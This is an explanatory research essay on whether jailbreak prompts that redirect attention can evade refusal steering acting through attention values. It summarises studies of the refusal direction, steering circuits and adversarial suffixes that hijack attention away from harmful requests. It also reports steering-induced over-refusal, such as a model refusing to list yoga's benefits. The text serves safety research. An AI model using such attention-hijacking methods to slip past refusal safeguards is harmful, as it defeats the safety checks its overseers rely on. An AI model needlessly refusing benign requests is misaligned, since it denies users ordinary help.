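# Can prompts that redirect attention evade safety steering that acts only on attention values?

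## Where a head attends, what it writes, and how steering changes a model

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves without retraining it. While the model runs, its operator adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it turns a prompt into a reply). This shifts the reply towards or away from some behaviour. Safety steering uses this method to make a model refuse harmful requests.

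Much of steering's effect passes through attention, the part of a model that carries information from one word to another. Attention separately determines which earlier words the model draws on and what it copies from them. Some steering works almost entirely by changing what the model copies, while some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse) work by changing which words it draws on. Whether these jailbreaks evade this kind of steering depends on how the two processes interact.

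### One attention head

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position carries a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

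Each layer has a set of attention heads, which run in parallel, and a small network called the MLP, which processes each position separately. Information therefore moves between positions only through attention. This matters for refusal because a chat model starts its reply from the last position of the prompt, and any information at that position about the user's request came through attention heads.

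The standard form of the head comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. At each position the head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To work out its output at the current token, it compares that token's query q with the key kⱼ of each available token j, which gives a score:

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by √d keeps the scores of long vectors from growing so large that training stalls. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

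aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The head adds up the values in those proportions, a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, and a fourth learned matrix turns the sum into the vector the head writes to the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues write the weighted sums for all tokens together as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

Take a prompt of three tokens and a head at work on the third. Suppose that d is 4, so that √d is 2, and that the third token's query has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the three keys. The scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by the total of 11.11 gives attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Let the values be (4, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and let the first number in each stand for evidence that the request is harmful. Leaving out the final matrix, the head writes:

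0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (2.75, 0.58)

If the values stay the same but the scores are reversed to 0, 1 and 2, the weights become 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and the head writes (1.03, 1.15). If the weights instead stay at their original values and the first token's value changes from (4, 0) to (1, 0), the head writes (0.76, 0.58). Both changes cut the evidence of harm by more than half, the first by shifting weight to other tokens and the second by shrinking the first token's value.

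Elhage and colleagues treat where a head attends and what it writes as two separable operations. The query-key (QK) pathway sets the attention weights, which determine where the head attends. The output-value (OV) pathway determines what the head copies from each token and writes to the residual stream. Once the weight on a token is fixed, the token's effect on the head's output depends only on its value.

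In a model that writes from left to right, no head lets a token attend to later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this with a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get no weight. In the example, the second token can attend only to the first token and itself. With scores of 2 and 1 for those two, its weights would be 0.731 and 0.269 whatever the third token was. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) gives the same masked formula for today's left-to-right models.

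Because the mask applies in every layer, text after a request cannot change what the model computes at the request's tokens. It can only change what later positions draw from those tokens. Text before the request can change both.

### The refusal direction

A chat model's activations differ in a regular way between harmful requests and harmless ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, turned that difference into a vector that can switch refusal on and off. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the instruction, where the model is about to reply. Then they averaged each group and subtracted:

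r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

If the activations average (5, 1) on harmful prompts and (2, 1) on harmless ones, then r is the difference, (3, 0). This subtraction, called the difference-of-means method, cancels whatever the two groups have in common, such as being short instructions in English. Each combination of layer and token position yields a candidate vector. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 32 further prompts of each kind and kept the one that best induced refusal when added and best prevented it when removed, while otherwise disturbing the model little. The direction of that vector is the refusal direction.

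Steering adds the vector to the residual stream at a single layer, at every token position. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) write this step in *What Drives Representation Steering?* as h ← h + αs, where h is the activation, s the steering vector and α its strength. A positive α pushes the model towards refusal and a negative one towards compliance. Arditi and colleagues also tested ablation, which removes the activation's component along the refusal direction at every layer and position.

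They ran these tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Ablation made the models comply with harmful instructions they had previously refused, and addition made them refuse harmless ones. With the vector added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The name "refusal direction" describes the vector's effect, and Arditi and colleagues leave open whether the vector represents refusal, harm, danger or something with no simple name.

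*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still uses the recipe, with 450 prompts of each kind. The idea of a single direction has held up less well. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

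Yet steering along any of them had much the same result. It increased refusals of harmful prompts, but also over-refusal, the refusal of harmless ones. So raising α, the obvious remedy when steering is too weak, also increases over-refusal.

### Three senses of "confined to values"

Value-only steering changes a head's values but not its attention weights. At least three procedures fit that description, and an argument about one may not hold for the others.

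**Adding a vector to the values inside a head** is value-only steering by construction. It cannot change the head's own attention weights, because the attention scores depend on queries and keys but not on values. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, computing a difference-of-means vector from a head's values and adding it to the value at every token. On a test of common misconceptions, this raised the share of LLaMA 3.1 8B's answers that were both true and informative from 46.1% to 83.1%. The paper also steers power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), but not refusal, so its results don't establish how well strict value-only steering would work for safety.

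Steering the queries, unlike steering the values, directly changes where a head attends. A vector added to the query changes each token's score by an amount that depends on that token's key. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found in *Don't Lose Focus* that query steering often drew attention away from the tokens a model relies on for reasoning and retrieval, and that this effect grew as the steering got stronger.

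Adding the same vector to every key doesn't change the attention weights. It shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount, which leaves the output of softmax unchanged. For example, scores of 7, 6 and 5 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Torop and colleagues prove this for a head without positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position.

**Adding a vector to the residual stream.** The refusal steering of Arditi and colleagues is of this kind. The vector enters the stream before the heads read it, so, as Luo and colleagues point out, it alters queries, keys, values and the MLP's output all at once. Cheng and colleagues expand the attention score to show what happens to the weights. Let x be the stream at the current token, yⱼ the stream at token j, and M the product of the query and key matrices. Adding s at both positions gives, before the division by √d:

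(x + s)M(yⱼ + s) = xMyⱼ + xMs + sMyⱼ + sMs

The terms xMs and sMs are the same for every token j, so they cancel in the softmax. The cancellation is inexact in real models, which also rescale the stream before each layer reads it. The term sMyⱼ differs from token to token, so it can change where the head attends. The procedure therefore doesn't confine the vector to the value pathway. Whether a vector acts mainly through values depends on the vector and the model, and has to be determined by experiment.

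In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) took vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning and fed them into one projection of the final layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, feeding a vector into any single query or key projection had little effect, but feeding it into the value projection of one particular head recovered the vector's full gain in accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, no single projection recovered the gain. Cheng and colleagues report that refusal steering also acts mainly through values.

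Elhage and colleagues proposed a thought experiment in which you run a model once, save all its attention weights, and run it again with those weights held fixed. Cheng and colleagues did this with steered models. For each new token, they first ran the model without steering and stored every head's attention weights. They then ran it with steering on the same text, using the stored weights at every layer, and took the next token from this second run.

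Freezing the attention weights stops the steering vector from changing them, so it measures how much the steering depends on those changes. It does not protect against a prompt that draws attention away from the harmful request, because the frozen weights are the ones the unsteered model computes for that same prompt and therefore preserve the redirection.

Freezing is also the only one of these procedures that holds attention fixed throughout the model. Adding a vector to the values inside a head in layer 10 doesn't change the attention weights of any head in that layer, because the layer's heads all read the same input in parallel. But it changes what the steered head writes to the residual stream. The heads in layer 11 compute their queries and keys from that stream, so their attention can change too. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition when the earlier head's output feeds a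 later query, and K-composition when it feeds a later key.

Even if steering is confined to the last layer, where there are no later heads to affect, it can change the next token, and the model then attends to a different text. "Value-only" therefore describes only the steered head.

### Jailbreaks and the question they raise

Here, a jailbreak is a change to the input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker controls only the prompt, while the model's parameters, the steering vector and its strength stay as the operator set them. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report of the same name, notes that sophisticated attackers can often bypass current defences.

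Some jailbreaks work at least partly through attention redirection: they shift attention weights away from the harmful request and towards other tokens. This looks like trouble for steering that acts through values. Such steering changes what heads copy but leaves it largely to the model, and so to the prompt, to determine where they attend. In the three-token example, reversing the scores cut the evidence of harm from 2.75 to 1.03 without touching a single value. Can a prompt do the same to a steered model's refusal? The question divides into three:

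- Does redirection weaken the steered signal itself? If the steering vector reaches a head through the values of the tokens it attends to, a head that attends elsewhere might pick up less of the vector, or it might pick up just as much.
- Does redirection remove the other evidence of harm on which refusal depends? Heads also carry the content of the request to the position where the reply begins. A model could receive the steering vector at full strength and still comply because that content never arrived.
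- What do steered models actually do when someone attacks them? Here it matters whether the attacks are static, meaning prepared without regard to the defence, or adaptive, meaning made against the steered model itself.

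## How refusal steering acts through the value pathway

Cheng and colleagues traced refusal steering through three chat models: Google's Gemma 2 2B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B. (The last number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters.) Adding the refusal vector made the models refuse harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark.

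Steering cut the models' compliance with harmless prompts from at least 99% to at most 3%, and raised their compliance with harmful prompts from at most 4% to at least 80%.

The vector entered the residual stream at layer 15 in Gemma, 12 in Llama and 20 in Qwen. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out, anything added at one layer carries forward to every later one, so all the later heads and MLPs can read the vector. Cheng and colleagues wanted to know which of these components turn it into a refusal, and through which inputs.

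### Tracing the effect

The main tool was activation patching, which involves copying an activation from one run of a model into another and measuring how much the output changes. Here both runs process the same text, one with steering and one without. If copying one attention head's output from the steered run into the unsteered run pushes the model towards refusal, that head carries part of the steering effect.

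Refusal spans a whole answer, so Cheng and colleagues patched over many tokens. They collected steered and unsteered answers to both kinds of prompt, ran each answer through the model with and without steering, and kept the positions where the two runs predicted different next tokens. For Gemma, they kept about 40,000 of roughly 154,000 positions. At each position, they measured how strongly the model favoured the steered run's token over the unsteered run's.

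They patched edges, which are connections from the output of one component to an input of a later one. An attention head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, so the method can score an edge into a head's values separately from an edge into its queries.

Qwen has 195,865 edges from the steering layer onwards, far too many to patch one at a time. Cheng and colleagues estimated the effect of each edge from gradients, which give the rate at which the measure changes as an activation changes:

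effect of an edge ≈ (u_steered − u_unsteered) · (average gradient of m with respect to v)

Here u is the output of the earlier component, v is the input to the later one, and m measures how strongly the model favours the steered token. If steering changes u by (2, 0) and the average gradient is (0.5, 3), the edge scores 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1. The average covers several steering strengths between zero and full, because a model's response isn't proportional to the size of the steering vector.

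Keeping only the highest-scoring edges gives a circuit, a small part of the model that does most of the work. For the difference-of-means vector, these circuits reproduced at least 85% of the steering effect:

| Model | Edges in the circuit | All edges from the steering layer on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 900 | 8,790 | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13,500 | 124,441 | 10.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 16,100 | 195,865 | 8.2% |

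In Llama, a random circuit twice as large did poorly. Cheng and colleagues trained two more refusal vectors for Gemma and Llama, one by raising the probability of desired answers and the other by raising it relative to that of undesired answers. A circuit found with one vector preserved most of the effect of the others, so the route doesn't seem to depend on the method used to make the vector.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) also finds that refusal steering is localised. In four models, steering 28% to 48% of the components upstream of the steering point reproduced 88% to 101% of the full effect. Those percentages count whole components, so they aren't comparable with the shares of edges above. The study also reports that attention layers supply most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless content, while the MLPs' contributions are more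 spread out and sometimes work against refusal.

Few of the strongest edges in Cheng and colleagues' circuits lead to queries or keys, the inputs that determine where a head attends. In Qwen, edges into queries make up 65% of all edges but only 4.9% of the 1,500 strongest. Of those 1,500, another 0.9% lead to keys, 24% to values and 56% to MLPs. In Gemma, none of the 100 strongest edges leads to a query or a key.

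Weaker edges into queries still make up 37% of Qwen's circuit and 35% of Llama's, and together they could have a strong effect. Cheng and colleagues tested this by disabling whole pathways.

### Disabling one pathway at a time

To freeze attention, they replaced the steered run's attention weights with those from an unsteered run on the same text. To freeze the values, they took only the values from the unsteered run and let the steered run compute its own attention weights.

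The three-token head from the previous section shows the difference. Without steering, its attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, its values are (4, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and it writes (2.75, 0.58). Suppose steering adds (2, 0) to every value and also changes the weights to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The head then writes:

- **with ordinary steering:** 0.5 × (6, 0) + 0.3 × (2, 2) + 0.2 × (3, 1) = (4.20, 0.80)
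- **with attention frozen:** 0.665 × (6, 0) + 0.245 × (2, 2) + 0.090 × (3, 1) = (4.75, 0.58)
- **with values frozen:** 0.5 × (4, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 2) + 0.2 × (1, 1) = (2.20, 0.80)

In this invented case, steering raises the first number only by changing the values. Its effect on the attention weights lowers that number.

Cheng and colleagues also tried two narrower interventions. One removed the steering vector from the input to every head's value calculation. This removes each head's steering value vector, which is the head's direct response to the steering vector. The other intervention removed the steering vector from the input to every MLP.

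All the results are attack success rates, which here means the share of prompts with which the model complied. For harmless prompts, an answer counted as compliance if it contained no stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot". For harmful prompts, the classifier LlamaGuard 2 judged whether the answer contained unsafe content. The table gives compliance in per cent, and its last column averages the six changes from ordinary steering, in percentage points.

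| Condition | Harmless: Gemma | Harmless: Llama | Harmless: Qwen | Harmful: Gemma | Harmful: Llama | Harmful: Qwen | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 99 | 100 | 99.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | |
| Ordinary steering | 0 | 3 | 2 | 80 | 85 | 83 | |
| Attention frozen | 3 | 14 | 7 | 74 | 70 | 70 | 8.83 |
| Values frozen | 57 | 99 | 49 | 6 | 25 | 33 | 64.00 |
| Steering value vectors removed | 35 | 89 | 19 | 20 | 47 | 37 | 47.00 |
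| Direct effect on MLPs removed | 29 | 53 | 62 | 57 | 9 | 50 | 45.17 |

Ordinary steering moved compliance by about 89 points on average. Freezing attention therefore removed about a tenth of the effect, and freezing values removed more than two thirds. An earlier version of the paper gave 8.75 for frozen attention. With its values frozen, Llama complied with 99% of harmless prompts, almost as if it were unsteered.

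Freezing the attention patterns lowered compliance with harmful prompts by 15 points in Llama and 13 in Qwen, so a small part of the vector's effect in those models comes from changing where heads attend.

The figures also don't divide the effect into separate shares. The changes for frozen attention, frozen values and the MLPs add up to 118 points, but steering produced a change of only 89. The routes depend on one another, since a head writes to the residual stream and an MLP reads the result, so disabling either one can block the effect that passes through both.

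### Changing attention and needing to change it

Steering can change attention substantially without relying on that change to work. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) shows a visible change in attention in Gemma 2 2B, one of the models Cheng and colleagues studied. The prompt was "How can I make a cake?", and the vector promoted references to dates and publication details. Applying the vector at every token sharply reduced attention from each token to itself and among the words of the instruction. Applying it only to the prompt changed attention much less.

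A picture of changed attention weights can't show whether the change affects the behaviour or is only a side effect. The change may even be harmful, since the same paper suggests that the disruption could explain why steering at every token does more damage to a model's other abilities. Freezing tests whether the change matters by restoring the old attention weights. If refusal steering worked by making heads attend to different words, this should have undone the steering, but it mostly didn't.

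A fixed steering vector may work better through values because simple changes to the value pathway also act along a fixed direction. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* compares steering with small changes to a model's matrices, in a simplified kind of attention. The simplest changes to the value or output matrix shift the residual stream along a single direction, whatever the text, while the same kind of change to the query or key matrix shifts it in directions that depend on the context. But when training could alter all the attention matrices together, changes to queries and keys also contributed meaningfully.

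### What the heads write

The steering value vector explains most of what happens in the value pathway. For a head h and a steering vector s, Cheng and colleagues define it as:

svv(s) = (s ⊙ γ)W

Before each attention layer, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it entry by entry (⊙) by a learned vector γ. W is the product of the head's value and output matrices, so it maps what the head reads to what it writes.

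Let s be (2, 1) and γ be (1, 0.5), which gives s ⊙ γ = (2, 0.5). Suppose one head's matrix turns any pair (a, b) into (2b, 3a), and another's turns the pair into (a, 0). The first head's steering value vector is then (1, 6), and the second's is (2, 0). So a single steering vector makes each head write something different.

Nothing in the formula comes from the prompt. The prompt can affect how strongly a head writes its steering value vector, but not the vector's direction.

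Removing the steering value vectors changed compliance by 47.00 points, 73.4% of the change from freezing the values. The remainder comes from indirect effects, in which steered heads and MLPs change the residual stream and later heads then copy different content from it. Freezing the values also blocks these indirect effects, but removing the steering value vectors does not.

To see what these vectors represent, Cheng and colleagues used a method called the logit lens. It compares a vector with the output vector of every token in the model's vocabulary and lists the tokens that the vector would promote most. Some of the results are easy to read:

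| Model | Decoded vector | Tokens near the top of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Steering vector itself | "disambiguazione", "httphttps", "Lähteet" |
| Gemma 2 2B | Layer 16, head 1 | "prohibition", "forbidding", "safety" |
| Gemma 2 2B | Layer 22, head 1 | "integrity", "honesty", "subversive" |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Layer 15, head 15 | "forbidden", "prohibited", "cannot" |
| Qwen 3 8B | Layer 22, head 4 | "forbidden", "prohibited", "illegal" |

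The Gemma rows are for the vector trained to make the desired answers more probable. That vector looks meaningless when decoded directly, but several heads turn it into words about prohibition. Head 1 in Gemma's layer 16 produced synonyms of "forbidden" for all three kinds of refusal vector. Qwen's steering vector was readable even when decoded directly, with "illegal" ranked first.

The decoded words are weaker evidence than the ablations. Cheng and colleagues picked them by hand from each vector's top 20 tokens, and the full lists also contain unrelated tokens, such as "DockStyle" in the list for the Gemma head that promotes "prohibition". Decoding also ignores what later layers do with a vector. Still, the words fit the ablation results, since removing heads that write "forbidden" should weaken refusal.

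One head in layer 17 of Gemma worked against the steering, and its vector decoded to words about harm only after Cheng and colleagues reversed its sign. They suggest that a vector that expresses a concept well in some heads may unavoidably express the opposite in others.

### The route through the MLPs

Refusal steering acts through the MLPs as well as through attention values. Removing the vector's direct effect on the MLPs changed compliance by 45.17 points, almost as much as removing the steering value vectors.

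An MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Sinii and colleagues give its basic form:

MLP(x) = f(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

A learned matrix W₁ multiplies the input x, and the list b₁ shifts the result. The function f then transforms each number nonlinearly, often by replacing negative numbers with zero. A second matrix and a second shift produce the output.

Because of the nonlinearity f, a steering vector can switch parts of an MLP on or off. For example, a unit might subtract 3 from the evidence of harm in the residual stream and output zero if the result is negative. With evidence of 2, it outputs zero. If steering adds 2 more, it outputs 1, and the MLP starts to write that unit's output direction to the stream.

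Steering adds the vector at every position, including the one where the reply begins, so this part of the MLP's input doesn't depend on attention weights. A prompt can't block this route merely by drawing a head's attention elsewhere. But the MLP's input is the whole stream at its position, which includes what the heads have moved there from the request. In the example, steering switched on the unit only because there was already some evidence of harm. Without that evidence, the total would have been 2 and the unit would have stayed off.

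The relative importance of the two routes varied with the model and the direction of steering. When Llama was steered to refuse harmless prompts, removing the steering value vectors weakened the effect by 86 points, compared with 50 for removing the MLPs. In Qwen, the same kind of steering depended far more on the MLPs (60 points against 17). The MLPs also mattered more when Llama was steered to comply with harmful prompts (76 points against 38). Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine the MLPs in depth.

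Sinii and colleagues found that the MLP plays an important role in steering a different behaviour, mathematical reasoning. They added vectors trained for the second-to-last layer after the final layer's attention instead of before it, so the vectors bypassed that layer's attention heads. This preserved more than half of the accuracy gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 70% in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Steering values for other behaviours

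Cheng and colleagues added their vector to the residual stream and then traced the route by which it acted. Torop and colleagues instead added vectors directly to the values of selected attention heads. A judge model rated how strongly each answer showed the target behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 4. Value-only steering raised the score for power-seeking from 1.83 to 2.98 in LLaMA 3.1 8B, and the score for corrigibility from 1.56 to 3.17 in Gemma 2 9B. Together with the gain in truthful answers described earlier, these results show that steering values alone can have a strong effect.

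Steering the values alone also did better than ordinary steering of layer outputs, which scored 2.49 and 2.45 in the same two tests. Torop and colleagues limited the strength of each method so that no more than 3% of answers in a validation set became ungrammatical or incoherent, which makes the comparison fair. Steering the queries as well raised the corrigibility score further, to 3.61, so changes in attention can add to the effect even when most of it comes from the values.

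Value steering is also faster than editing attention weights, because the fastest software for computing attention never builds the full table of weights that such an edit requires. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) edits the values that a model stores for the tokens it has read. The edit happens once, when the model reads the prompt, and changes only the contribution of the edited token.

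But steering doesn't always act mainly through values. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) studies looped transformers, which run the same layers several times over. On a task with eight linked steps, steering one such model, Ouro, raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 251 out of 256. Copying only the steered attention weights into the unsteered model produced 248 correct answers, while copying only the steered values produced none. This is nearly the reverse of the refusal result. The steering vectors in that study had to make the model carry out a particular step of a computation, which may depend much more on attending to the right positions than refusal does.

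### What the refusal experiments leave open

Cheng and colleagues tested one behaviour at one layer in each model, the layer where the difference-of-means vector worked best. They warn that some of their findings may be specific to refusal. Steering at a different layer could also change the balance between values and MLPs, since the vector would pass through different components.

A more serious gap is that Cheng and colleagues did not run their ablations while adding the steering vector on harmful prompts, which is what a defender would do. They added it on harmless prompts and subtracted it on harmful ones.

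Results for suppressing refusal may not hold for producing it, and vice versa. In a further experiment, Llama's difference-of-means vector could still suppress refusal with all but 9 of its 3,072 entries set to zero. Compliance on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful prompts, fell only from 87% to 83%. But the reduced vector could hardly produce refusal, and compliance with harmless prompts rose from 3% to 95.5%.

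The harmful prompts were also plain requests. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides a straightforward query for each of its 100 harmful behaviours and keeps its jailbreak prompts separate. The unsteered models complied with 0% to 4% of the requests, which is consistent with plain wording. The heads in these experiments therefore processed requests that were neither disguised nor surrounded with distracting text.

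The frozen-attention result shows that steering still mostly works when the vector can't change attention. It doesn't yet show whether steering is robust to prompts that change attention.

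## How jailbreak prompts redirect attention

Researchers have measured how jailbreak prompts affect attention in models running without steering. In an early measurement from 2024, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful instructions through Qwen 1.8B Chat in three versions: alone, with an adversarial suffix (an optimised string placed after the request), and with a random suffix of the same length. The activation at the last token of the prompt pointed strongly along the refusal direction with no suffix or a random one, but with the adversarial suffix it was similar to the activation for a harmless instruction.

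Arditi and colleagues then picked the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction on plain harmful instructions. These heads normally attend to the instruction, but the adversarial suffix shifted their attention to itself, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. The random suffix is an important control because any added text takes some attention away from the request. However, they tested only one adversarial suffix in one small model, and they call the analysis preliminary.

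### The path from the suffix to the reply

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied the same effect on a much larger scale. They collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, one of the three models in which Cheng and colleagues traced refusal steering. Each suffix was optimised against a single harmful instruction. Combining the suffixes with 741 harmful instructions gave nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded each answer from 0 to 1, and a grade of 0.65 or more counted as a successful jailbreak. For comparison, they also made 100 suffixes each for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B.

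The suffixes differed greatly in strength. Most of the Gemma suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues use "universality" for the percentage of instructions on which a suffix works.

Because of the causal mask, a suffix can only affect later positions. These are the few markers between the user's text and the model's reply, and then the tokens of the reply. The markers are part of the chat template, the fixed text that a chat program puts around each message. Both the markers and the reply tokens can attend back to the suffix.

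Ben-Tov and colleagues used attention knockout to find out which positions matter. This method stops one group of tokens from attending to another in every layer. They applied it to 1,000 successful jailbreaks, and nearly all of them failed when the final template tokens could not attend to the suffix. Blocking other paths, such as the one from the suffix to the start of the reply, stopped the attacks only occasionally.

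The suffix seems to do more than get the model to open with a word of agreement. When Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the test with replies that already had a compliant opening, cutting the path to the template tokens still defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

They also ran the test in reverse, with activation patching. They took 300 pairs of prompts, each with one failed and one successful attack using the same harmful instruction. Then they copied the attention heads' outputs at the final template tokens, in all layers, from the successful run into the failed run. This turned most of the failures into successes. Also copying the outputs at the first few tokens of the reply added only a little.

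Other research also suggests that refusal forms partly at the template tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that a linear classifier can detect harmfulness from the markers that open the model's turn, in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and other families. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the smallest changes to activations that restore refusal. These changes fall mostly on the request's tokens in early layers and shift towards the template tokens after it in middle layers, though some remain on the request, especially on its punctuation. So information about harm seems to move from the request to the template across layers, and an adversarial suffix interferes with that transfer.

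Neither of Ben-Tov and colleagues' tests shows how it interferes. Take a head at the last template token that can attend to the request, to one other token and to the suffix, with scores of 1, 0 and 2. Its attention weights are 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. If the three values carry 4, 0 and 1 units of evidence of harm, the head writes:

0.245 × 4 + 0.090 × 0 + 0.665 × 1 = 1.64

Knocking out the suffix leaves scores of 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.731 and 0.269, so the head now writes 0.731 × 4 = 2.92. The knockout removes the suffix's content and also redistributes its attention to the remaining tokens. In this example, the change in output comes entirely from the second effect, because the suffix's content was weak evidence of harm. In another head, the suffix's content might count against refusal. Both cases would look the same in a knockout test. Patching leaves the same ambiguity because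 it copies the head's finished output, which already combines weights and values.

### How much the suffix contributes

Ben-Tov and colleagues next measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to what attention writes at the last template token. In a given layer, the contribution of token i is a sum over the layer's heads:

yᵢ = sum over heads of aᵢxᵢW

Here aᵢ is the attention weight that the head gives to token i, xᵢ is the residual stream at that token, and W is the product of the head's value and output matrices. Adding up the contributions of all tokens gives y, the layer's whole attention output at that position. The dominance score of a group of tokens T, such as the suffix, is:

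dominance of T = (sum of yᵢ over T) · y / (y · y)

The score measures how far the group's contribution points in the same direction as the total, and the groups' scores add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (1, 0) and everything else (0, 1). The total y is (4, 2), so y · y is 20. The suffix scores (3 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 20 = 0.7, the request scores 0.2 and the rest scores 0.1.

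This score combines attention weight with value content. A contribution of (3, 1) could come from a weight of 0.5 on content of (6, 2), or from a weight of 0.1 on content of (30, 10). A high score therefore shows that a suffix supplies much of what the heads write, but doesn't prove that it draws a lot of attention.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared optimised adversarial suffixes with five other kinds of suffix, attaching each kind to the same 30 harmful instructions. The other kinds were random text, irrelevant sentences, instructions about style, forceful but harmless instructions, and hand-written jailbreaks. Averaged over the upper half of Gemma's layers, the optimised suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the others, including the hand-written jailbreaks. Successful attacks also heavily suppressed the contribution of the harmful request.

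In one pair of prompts, the request's influence began to fade after about layer 7 with an optimised suffix, and the suffix dominated after about layer 15. This didn't happen with a random suffix. Cheng and colleagues added their refusal vector to Gemma at layer 15, so the suffix supplies most of the attention output in the layers where steering takes effect. However, the dominance score sums over all the heads in a layer, so it can't show whether the suffix dominated the particular heads that turn the vector into refusal.

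Suffixes with higher dominance scores also tend to be more universal, meaning that they work on more instructions. Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged the dominance score of each of 350 suffixes over 30 instructions and compared it with the number of instructions the suffix worked on. In layer 20 of Gemma, the rank correlation was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), where 1 would mean that the two measures rank the suffixes identically and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. Gemma's correlations were highest in layers 18 to 21 and absent in the first and last layers. In Qwen 2.5, the correlation in the best layer was 0.62 (0.46 to 0.74).

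A correlation of 0.55 is moderate, and means that dominance accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in the suffixes' ranks (0.55² ≈ 0.30). The confidence interval may also be too narrow, because many of the Gemma suffixes were intermediate versions from the same optimisation runs and so weren't independent.

Ben-Tov and colleagues checked the correlation in two other ways. First, they replaced the dominance score with a measure based only on the largest attention weights from the last template token to the suffix. They found a similar trend, which suggests that the weights matter, and not only the content. Second, they repeated the comparison using only attacks that the model had refused. The more universal suffixes were again more dominant, so a suffix can strongly redirect attention and still fail on a particular request.

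### Attention to the request in three kinds of attack

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured attention weights alone. For each head, they added up the weights that the last token of the prompt gives to the harmful request. They then divided the total with the jailbreak text present by the total without it:

attention rate = (weight on the request with the jailbreak text) / (weight on the request alone)

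A rate of 1 means the head attends to the request as much as before, and a rate of 0.3 means it has lost 70% of that attention.

The experiments used 100 harmful requests and four models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The attention rate fell in all four models as each suffix was optimised. In Gemma, the median over all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3.

The starting value matters because the attention rate falls whenever a prompt gets longer. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 20 request tokens and 20 others, the request gets half. Adding 60 tokens of any kind reduces the request's share to 20 out of 100, which is an attention rate of 0.4. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the suffix stayed the same length throughout, so the drop from 0.8 to 0.3 reflects the suffix's content, not its length.

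Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in two other kinds of attack, one that rewrites the text around the request and one that puts example conversations before it. These attacks don't naturally progress from failure to success in steps, so they created steps by replacing varying amounts of the jailbreak text with a neutral placeholder. In all four models, as they left more of the original text in place, the attack succeeded more often and the attention rate fell.

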